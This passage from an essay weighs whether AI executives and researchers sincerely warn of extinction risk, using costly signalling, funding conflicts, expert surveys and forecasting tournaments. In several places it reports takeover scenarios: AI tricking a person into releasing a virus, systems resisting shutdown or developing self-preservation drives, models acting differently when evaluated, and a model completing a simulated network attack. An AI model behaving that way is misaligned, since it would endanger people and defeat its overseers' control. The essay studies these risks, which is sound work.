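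The record on regulatory capture is mixed. At that hearing Altman also proposed that the government license the most powerful models, which is what an established company would want if it hoped to keep newcomers out. But a year later Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have burdened them while sparing most small rivals, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The most likely explanation is that the companies preferred no binding rules at all.

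Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving AI is harder to classify, because it would stop anyone from overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic but would also stop the growth their investors are paying for. To justify the charge of regulatory capture, a critic has to name a particular rule and show who would have to obey it and who could afford to comply.

People who warn for money or attention should start when warning can bring them some, and Yudkowsky started long before that. More recent speakers have more to gain, and Musk's case looks bad. His foundation supplied 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the Future of Life Institute's 2021 budget, according to Techdirt. In March 2023 he signed the institute's letter asking for a pause and incorporated his own AI company. A pause would have been very convenient for him, as a newcomer who was behind. But he had been saying much the same thing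 since 2014, so the convenience doesn't show that he was pretending.

### Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2026 Scott Alexander answered the cynics on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He isn't neutral, since he co-wrote "AI 2027". He calls the cynics' stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

**Many people with no AI shares also give the warning, which is enough to refute the idea that companies made it up.** Alexander cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He carelessly says that neither Hinton nor Bengio belonged to a major AI company, though Hinton had spent a decade at Google before he left in 2023. Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are "just as worried" is a guess, because he gives no matching figure for company employees.

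Agreement from independent experts isn't enough to show that the heads of AI companies believe their own warnings. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be a cynic even if every meteorologist agrees with him. But their agreement makes his honesty less important, because nobody has to rely on his word.

**The company heads warned about AI before they had companies.** This is Alexander's best argument, and it is strongest for Dario Amodei. A 62-page document records a debate from October 2013 between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglect safety. That year he also hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition. Hedley later told the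 New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money, which suggests that Brockman didn't see talk of extinction as a way to do so.

A financial interest can't have caused a belief that came before it, though it can sustain that belief or change how someone talks about it. Lovely noticed that Amodei, too, sounded more optimistic in 2024, when his company had grown and he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go.

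The argument is weaker for Altman and Musk. Altman's 2015 post came only ten months before he started OpenAI, and fear of superintelligence was part of its pitch. Alexander says that Musk had no business ventures in AI in 2014, but Musk had by then invested in DeepMind, which Google bought that year. Musk said he invested to keep an eye on the technology.

**A plot to use the warnings as marketing would be "incredibly dumb".** The newsletter Big Technology argues that the warnings worked against AI companies' commercial interests. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to list their shares. The newsletter concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure".

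That was premature. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day at $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard. That was disappointing but not a failure, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Companies also do stupid things fairly often, so the fact that a plot would be stupid is only a modest argument against it.

Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that AI companies pay "lip service to slowing down" to appease their employees and prevent a mass exodus, NDTV reported. That motive would make sense, because a speech meant for staff could still be worth making even if it worried investors a little. It is also compatible with his earlier claim that executives are privately afraid, since they could be honest about their fear and still mislead people about whether they plan to act on it.

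Alexander has refuted the claim that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots, but not the milder claim that they believe in the danger and also use it to sell chatbots.

### What a sacrifice can show

A warning is easy to give, so people look for sacrifices as evidence that the speaker means it. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not think it worth the sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 for job applicants, who may take a difficult degree partly to prove an ability that employers can't see.

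A sacrifice separates sincere speakers from insincere ones only if it is larger than what an insincere person would gain from the act and smaller than what the act is worth to a sincere one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a fake whistleblower could expect $300,000 from fees and a book. A sincere one could expect the same money and would also be willing to give up $1.7 million to make a catastrophe less likely, so speaking out is worth $2 million to him.

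| Price of speaking out | Fake | Sincere | What the act shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Speaks | Speaks | Nothing |
| $1 million | Stays quiet | Speaks | The speaker is sincere |
| $5 million | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Nobody speaks, so there is nothing to judge |

Signing the 2023 statement belongs in the top row, since it cost most signatories a few minutes.

People differ in what they will give up, so a sacrifice makes sincerity more likely but doesn't prove it. Suppose 20% of sincere employees would give up a large sum to speak, but only 1% of insincere ones would. A listener who starts out 50% sure that an employee is sincere should become about 95% sure if the employee gives up the money. If the employee keeps it, the listener should drop only to about 45%, because most sincere people keep their money too. A sacrifice can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity even though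 its absence is very weak evidence of fraud. Critics who demand that every warner give up a fortune tend to miss this.

### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He said at the time that the shares were about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the policy and promised not to take back shares that former employees had already earned, so Kokotajlo kept his.

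His refusal should be judged by what he expected at the time, even if some critics would say that he therefore sacrificed nothing. He had no good reason to expect OpenAI to back down, and the sum was more than a little-known researcher could count on earning from interviews. His refusal is about as clear a costly signal as this dispute has produced. Most directly, it shows that he badly wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, and anger at his employer might also explain that. But his later work on a non-profit that forecasts AI catastrophes makes fear of AI the better explanation.

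Coxon's case is less clear, partly because accounts of it differ. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months, that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests (becomes theirs to keep), and that none of his had. The Standard reports that he left before his shares "fully" vested, which could suggest that some had. Mills's account is better because it comes from Coxon and includes the company's rule. Alexander writes that Coxon was likely giving up millions, which may be right, but Coxon hasn't published the size of his grant.

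He gave up his salary, stock that was two months away, and any that would have followed. He kept what he already owned, including his shares in OpenAI, which The Standard says could be worth a small fortune if that company lists in 2027.

The two months are the most informative detail, because an opportunist could have waited them out, collected the stock and posted the same thread. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved into safety research only a week before he resigned and that, by his own account, he barely considered the money when deciding. He also told his profiler that the size of the response surprised him. If so, he didn't expect fame as a reward. But he had taken advice from people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his posts, so he can't have expected to be ignored.

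At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." A few days later, after people had mocked him online, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, but did not say which ones.

This promise is weaker evidence than his resignation, because the shares were already damaging his reputation when he made it, and he can't pay until he sells them. Keeping the shares hadn't proved much either. If anything, a man who owns OpenAI stock and asks for a ban on improving AI is arguing against his own financial interest. His bluntness probably counts in his favour too. A con man would have prepared better answers than telling the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to quit and might go back to an AI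 company.

Big Technology says the warnings are bad for the companies but good for people like Coxon, who can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. As these rewards grow, a resignation becomes weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere person might expect to gain at least as much as they give up. Coxon's fame has made it harder for the next person who quits to show sincerity by resigning.

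Another limit of sacrifices is that they separate believers from fakes, but not correct believers from mistaken ones. People have given up everything they owned for prophecies that turned out to be false.

### Why keep building it?

The same test can be run in reverse. If people at AI companies think they might kill everyone, why do they go to work?

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. In his account, people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. Both descriptions come from a Brazilian report, Exame's *Ele trabalhou no Claude e no ChatGPT* (2026).

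Anthropic's reasoning isn't absurd, although Coxon called it "an arrogant gamble". Suppose that other companies will build a superintelligence anyway, with a 20% chance of disaster, and that a careful company in the lead could reduce this to 15%. Someone who believes those figures should join the careful company, even though it is building something that may well kill people. But if the company's entry makes everyone hurry and raises the chance to 25%, joining makes matters worse. People inside the company can't easily tell whether it is lowering or raising the risk, and both their large salaries and the wish to think well of themselves give them reason to believe it is lowering it.

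People who sincerely believe this argument and people who only want the salary both go to work. Going to work is therefore weak evidence about their sincerity, though it is a fair reason to question their judgement. People also fail to act on things they believe. A friend once urged Coxon to stop doing pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, and he carried on.

Economists have another version of the test. Tyler Cowen, for example, has asked people who expect catastrophe whether they are shorting the market. Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. This is worthwhile only if the price falls while there is still time to spend the profit. If AI kills everyone without much notice, nobody profits. In many scenarios AI shares also rise sharply beforehand, which would ruin anyone who had shorted them.

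A better question is whether they still save for old age. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over ten years works out to about 1% a year. That is close to the yearly risk of death for an American man of about 60, and men that age don't usually cash out their pensions, so ordinary saving is consistent with his estimate. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If that also covers ten years, it comes to about 11% a year, and someone who expected neither measure ought to be saving noticeably less.

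Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to whole markets in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). If investors expected either extinction or enormous wealth within a few decades, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise long-term interest rates. Rates were low, so investors evidently expected neither. This is some evidence that the forecasts are wrong, at least for anyone who trusts markets to price something that has never happened, but it isn't evidence that the forecasters are lying.

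### Money on both sides

Funding may shift even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

That gap could arise without anyone lying. Companies may pay for studies only of their most promising drugs, or researchers may give a sponsor the benefit of the doubt. The study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, but it suggests that praise from a company-funded report means little, because nearly all such reports are uncritical, and that an unfavourable one is rare enough to take seriously.

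People who warn about AI have conflicting financial incentives. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. Alarm about AI helps these groups raise money, but a ban on advanced AI, which some campaigners want, would shrink the fortunes that the money comes from.

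Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion, but the share count reported by Gulf News would make their whole stake worth about $40 billion. Even at the lower figure, they would keep more than $1 billion each on average, so the pledge doesn't remove their interest in the share price.

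People who reassure the public about AI also have interests, and theirs are easier to see. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Meta has set up four political action committees to fight state-level AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer reports. On the other side, Anthropic has spent $20 million on a group that supports AI regulation. Huang reportedly called Coxon's claims "deeply untrue" at an investment conference where he also predicted that Nvidia could grow by 70% in a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*. The remark comes second-hand from an investor who was there.

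In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him when his company, then worth $5.3 trillion, sells the chips that AI runs on. He answered that Nvidia's success depends on companies deploying AI safely. That is true of ordinary accidents, which would frighten customers away. But Amodei could say the same about Anthropic, so if the answer clears Huang of bias, it also clears Amodei.

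A chip maker who says that AI is safe is like the company-funded drug report, since he would probably say so whether or not it was true. It is harder to know how much to discount a warning from an AI company, because nobody has established whether warnings help or hurt its business. Calo, who sells neither chips nor chatbots, deserves less suspicion of a financial motive than either of them, and so does Bengio, though the two disagree.

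### Two models too dangerous to release

Twice, an AI company has announced a model and said that it was too risky to hand to the public.

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version. It feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and wasn't warning of extinction. Many researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

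OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was weak evidence of sincerity, because a company seeking publicity could have done the same. OpenAI had no product to sell yet, so it gave up little by withholding the model, and the announcement got far more attention than an ordinary research paper would have. Arguments made inside the company are better evidence, because they had no public audience. Alexander describes Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, as constantly insisting to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release.

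In April 2026 Anthropic, by then Amodei's own company, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would give access only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Critics again suspected advertising, and they had some reason to. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for a while, but it also got worldwide coverage for having built the most capable AI model for hacking.

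This time outsiders could check, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

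The test did more to settle whether Anthropic's claim had substance than any study of its motives could have. The model would have completed the same three attacks whether the company was sincere, delighted with the publicity, or both. But the institute was measuring hacking. It can't use repeated trials to test the larger claim about human extinction, so people who argue about that claim keep returning to motives.

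### Huang on Coxon

Huang came close to judging Coxon separately from his forecast. According to the Hindustan Times profile, Huang credited Coxon with courage but doubted his predictions and thought it irresponsible to forecast armageddon. Someone who takes that view has dropped the charge that Coxon is a grifter and has to explain why his forecast is wrong.

Huang offered little explanation. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the warnings were "not grounded in science". A few days later he said "enough predictions" and called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Whether a prediction is hurtful has no bearing on whether it is true. Saying 0% is also a prediction, and it leaves no room for error. That makes it a far stronger claim than Hubinger's "more than 10%", which allows that humanity will probably survive.

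Yudkowsky and Soares, who have been accused of grifting for years, ask readers of their website to stop arguing about motives. If discussing the danger is profitable, they write, "that doesn't affect whether the danger is real", and the same goes if it is unprofitable. They're right about that, but motives still matter to readers who can't follow the technical argument. Those readers have to rely partly on the people making it, and need to know whether those people mean what they say. Coxon and Kokotajlo very probably do. Huang, who disagrees with them, may be just as sincere, and at least one side is badly wrong about the odds.

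## Who is an expert on this, and how much does their agreement count?

A sincere speaker can still know too little about the subject. In September 2026, Scripps News asked people who expect AI to kill everyone how software would do it, and reported their answers in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, said a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares suggested it might not need a person, because it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the virus probably wouldn't work. He compared making one to building a Lego model without the instructions, except that the temperature and surroundings have to be right as well as the order of the pieces.

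Xing has doctorates in both computer science and microbiology, so he could follow the argument from one subject into the other, which few people in this dispute can do. He could still be wrong, because a procedure that is too hard for most human chemists might not be too hard for a superintelligence, and he has no more experience with one than anyone else.

### Whose field is it?

Judging how today's AI systems could lead to human extinction takes knowledge from several fields. Machine learning researchers can say how fast AI systems are improving and what training does to their goals. Computer security specialists know how hard it is to break out of a closed network and stay hidden. Biologists know what it takes to make a working pathogen, and people who study institutions know how governments and companies behave after an accident. Turning all this into a probability is a separate skill.

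The idea of the epistemic trespasser, which Levy applied to novices, comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, makes a similar charge against AI insiders, who he thinks know little about the domains that extinction would have to come from. The linguist Emily Bender also blames journalists, who she says construct the expertise they then report. Both criticisms are easy to make of Coxon, who had worked on pretraining and had done only a week of safety research when interviewers began asking him how humanity might end.

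No single field covers this question. If speaking outside their field disqualified people, LeCun, Pinker, Huang and Marcus would be disqualified too. A listener therefore can't use a speaker's field to decide which side to believe, but can use it to judge individual steps in an argument. Xing deserves trust when he says that viruses are hard to make, and his doubts are a reason to think extinction by virus is less likely. They have no bearing on a gradual loss of human control, which doesn't require anyone to make a virus.

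Some of the dispute may not be technical. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about history and philosophy, including whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating. Knowing how a neural network works doesn't settle any of these questions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His mistake was about history, and expertise in mining wouldn't have corrected it.

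Fisher and Severini therefore want a broader definition of an expert. That seems right for claims about the next fifty years. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, because researchers can test these by experiment.

Another philosopher, Mizrahi, doubts that expertise helps much with uncertain questions of any kind. His *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects studies in which experts show the same biases as everyone else. Professional software testers look for data that confirm what they already think, and judges' decisions shift with how a case is framed. He concludes that "an expert says so" is a weak argument. But people who share a bias can still differ greatly in what they know, so an overconfident doctor is still more likely than an overconfident patient to get a diagnosis right. Mizrahi's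 evidence counts more against estimates of the probability of extinction, which are judgements under extreme uncertainty, than against Hubinger's statement that alignment is unsolved, which is a report on his own field.

### When an expert changes sides

Hinton and Bengio spent decades building the technology they now warn about, and audiences tend to find that impressive. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind can carry more weight than the same opinion from someone who always held it, provided the change looks like a response to evidence and the expert doesn't seem swayed by bias. A likely example is Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted climate change and then accepted that humans were causing it. Bennington is more doubtful about Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who came to think an alien craft might be in the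 solar system. Loeb took a lot of criticism for this, which could mean he had good evidence or he liked the attention.

Hinton does fairly well by this test. In 2023 he said that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He was responding to what the new models could do, a subject he knows as well as anybody, and the conclusion was unwelcome to him because he had spent his career on the work. But he has also attributed some of his concern to being "mildly depressed", as Fisher and Severini note, and his mood isn't evidence about AI. His change of mind is good evidence that AI was advancing faster than a leading expert had expected, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because that also depends on matters he has no special knowledge of.

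Bengio raised the alarm in the same year. He and Hinton had worked on the same ideas for decades and were reacting to the same chatbots, so their changes of mind are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. LeCun saw the same chatbots and didn't change his mind. Anyone who counts the experts who changed their minds should also count those who looked at the same evidence and didn't.

Other changes of mind are less informative. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Christiano had worked on this danger for years, so what changed was mostly how soon he thought it could happen. Sam Altman sounds much less worried about extinction than he did in 2015. He may have learned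 something reassuring since then, but he also became the head of a leading AI company, so his change of mind fails Bennington's test for bias.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Famous converts are few, whereas the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, complains in the group's *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

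She and her colleagues ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, they wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round.) The average answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

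The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%, which a headline could report as fear doubling in a year.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, because it hasn't happened yet. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread in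 the profession, but it gives little reason to prefer a figure of 10% over 3% or 30%.

The other worry is that the people who answered may not be representative. The 51% comes to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, still a substantial minority. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. In the 2023 round, most of the groups the team could compare replied at similar rates.

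Self-selection can be much worse than that. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the average answer was 50.5%. Some of the difference may come from the wording and the date, but people who attend such an event are clearly not typical.

### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts give such different answers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

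Their answers fell into two clusters, so someone's answer to one question is a fair guide to their answers to the rest. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster expect advanced systems to act as agents and to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

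Many respondents also knew little about the argument they were judging. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a key step in the usual takeover argument, or had only heard the name. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than their colleagues did.

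Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the subject silly won't read about it. Field also had participants read a short article, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a good explanation should have changed them more, though one short reading is a weak test. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so comparisons between the groups can only be rough.

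### "At least 10%" and "not my top worry"

In April 2026 Nature reported on a survey in which only about 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their top concern. A sceptic could argue that this contradicts AI Impacts' figure of 51%, so one of the two must be wrong.

A researcher can take the risk of extinction or disempowerment seriously and still worry more about a nearer harm. She might, for example, think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control at some point and a 90% chance of flooding the next election with convincing lies. Asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, she says 10%. Asked what worries her most, she says the election, because that harm is close, very likely, and something she can act on. She might be wrong about that ranking, since the less likely harm is so much larger. But she hasn't contradicted herself, because her first answer is about likelihood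 and her second is about priority.

Some researchers take catastrophic risks from AI seriously but also think they are overstated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

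A smaller poll of 103 researchers found the same mix of views. The news site Cybernews conducted it in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Most thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI. But 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

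So we can't conclude from the 3% that researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, or from the 51% that half of them worry about it a lot.

A figure of 10% can also refer to a much smaller disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. By Carlsmith's comparison, Hurricane Katrina cost more than that without endangering the species. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions this study just after Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everybody. It explains the difference, but a hurried reader could still think the two estimates agree.

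### Specialists against forecasters

Surveys don't make people defend their opinions, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, with 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants made forecasts alone and then spent months in teams trying to change one another's minds, but the two groups' forecasts stayed far apart.

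The institute followed up in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It picked 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, and asked them to look for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring their views closer together. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Forecast | AI specialists, or the worried group | Superforecasters, or the sceptical group |
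|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 2022: AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| 2023: AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 2023: AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The 2023 gap is wider partly because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. They still disagreed at the end. The best question they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups said the answer would affect their views, but on average they expected it to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

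The bottom row of the table shows that, over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agree that AI may do terrible damage (defined broadly enough to include a large fall in population or well-being). This suggests that they disagree mainly about how fast the world changes and whether people will have time to adjust, which fits Fisher and Severini's view that much of this argument is about history. Misunderstanding didn't seem to be the main problem, since the institute found moderate evidence that each side understood the other's arguments.

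A novice can't simply side with the group that has better credentials, because the two groups have different kinds. The superforecasters earned theirs on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has yet scored a forecast for 2100. The specialists know more about AI, but some of them chose the field because they were already afraid of AI. A Bloomberg article, published in a Greek version by Insider.gr, calls the institute's later polls the best attempt its writers know of to forecast the effects of AI. It still gives "nobody knows" as the best answer to whether AI will kill us all, and "probably not" as the second best.

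### One expert and an echo

Readers can't simply add up the opinions of the 51% of researchers, 350 signatories and two Turing Award winners who think the danger is serious. Goldman worked out when a second opinion adds anything to the first.

Suppose a novice thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a much more capable AI system would resist being switched off. Then an expert says that it would. Suppose the expert would say so 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The novice should multiply the odds by 80/20, or 4. They become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

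Now a second expert, Y, agrees with X. To find out how much this adds, the novice has to divide one probability by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If the answer is 1, Y's agreement provides no evidence, however clever Y is. The table shows the results for four kinds of Y, using made-up figures.

| Who Y is | Chance that Y agrees if H is true | Chance that Y agrees if H is false | Odds multiply by | Novice's final belief in H |
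|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who is conditionally independent of X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 64% |
| A follower who believes whatever X believes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 31% |
| A moody follower who copies X only some of the time | 40% | 40% | 1 | 31% |
| A colleague who listens to X but checks the reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 40% |

Y's agreement with X in the top row shows why independence has to be conditional. Two good experts will often agree because both are responding to the same facts, and a novice wants that kind of agreement. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the matter is fixed, one tells you nothing more about the other. The moody follower disagrees with X more often than not, so he may look independent, but his agreement has nothing to do with whether X is right.

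Goldman describes two ways Y can do more than repeat X's view. Y might reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons, think of objections that X had missed, and find that they fail. Either way, Y might have noticed if X were wrong.

A novice who only counts experts can therefore be badly misled. Suppose three independent experts accept H while a hundred people reject it, but ninety-nine of the hundred are repeating their leader. If the leader and the three experts are each as reliable as X, the three multiply the odds of H by 64 and the hundred together divide them by 4. The novice should then side with the three and give H a probability of 64%.

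Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent until there is evidence otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often learn from the same few teachers and colleagues, as experts in the AI dispute have.

### Letters, laboratories and shared sources

The 10% estimate attributed to Hinton was originally Hubinger's. On Newsnight, Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable", and NDTV then reported that he "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Hinton has his own reasons for worrying, so his agreement is worth something, but it isn't a separate estimate. Hearing Hubinger's figure may also have influenced his judgment. Mizrahi cites a study in which estate agents, like students, started from a figure they were shown and adjusted it too little.

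A summary at the top of an article can have a similar effect. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credits "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" with an estimate of more than 10% "this decade". In the article itself, the estimate is Hubinger's alone and covers the next decade.

Language models are a clear example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers have ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much the same text, so asking 241 of them probably provides very little more evidence than asking one.

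**Open letters** have a different weakness, which is that they list only the people who agreed. More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but nobody published a list of those who read it and declined. For comparison, 350 is less than 2% of the number of researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2024. The signatories also endorsed a sentence someone else had written, and some may have signed because Hinton had. Less than two weeks after the statement, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini object that he made a divided profession sound united.

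A few names on a letter are still enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist believes in the danger, but they can't show what most scientists think. The scientists' letter of October 2026 is harder to attribute to a single workplace because its signatories came from 34 countries, but Hinton and Bengio led that one too.

Experts who work in the same industry can also hold views that aren't independent. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine experts who have warned of the danger, and says that Coxon's thread prompted many people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. They may already have shared his concerns, so the timing doesn't show that they took their views from him. But staff at these companies read the same papers and move between the same employers, as Coxon did, so if they share a mistaken assumption, none of them is well placed to notice it.

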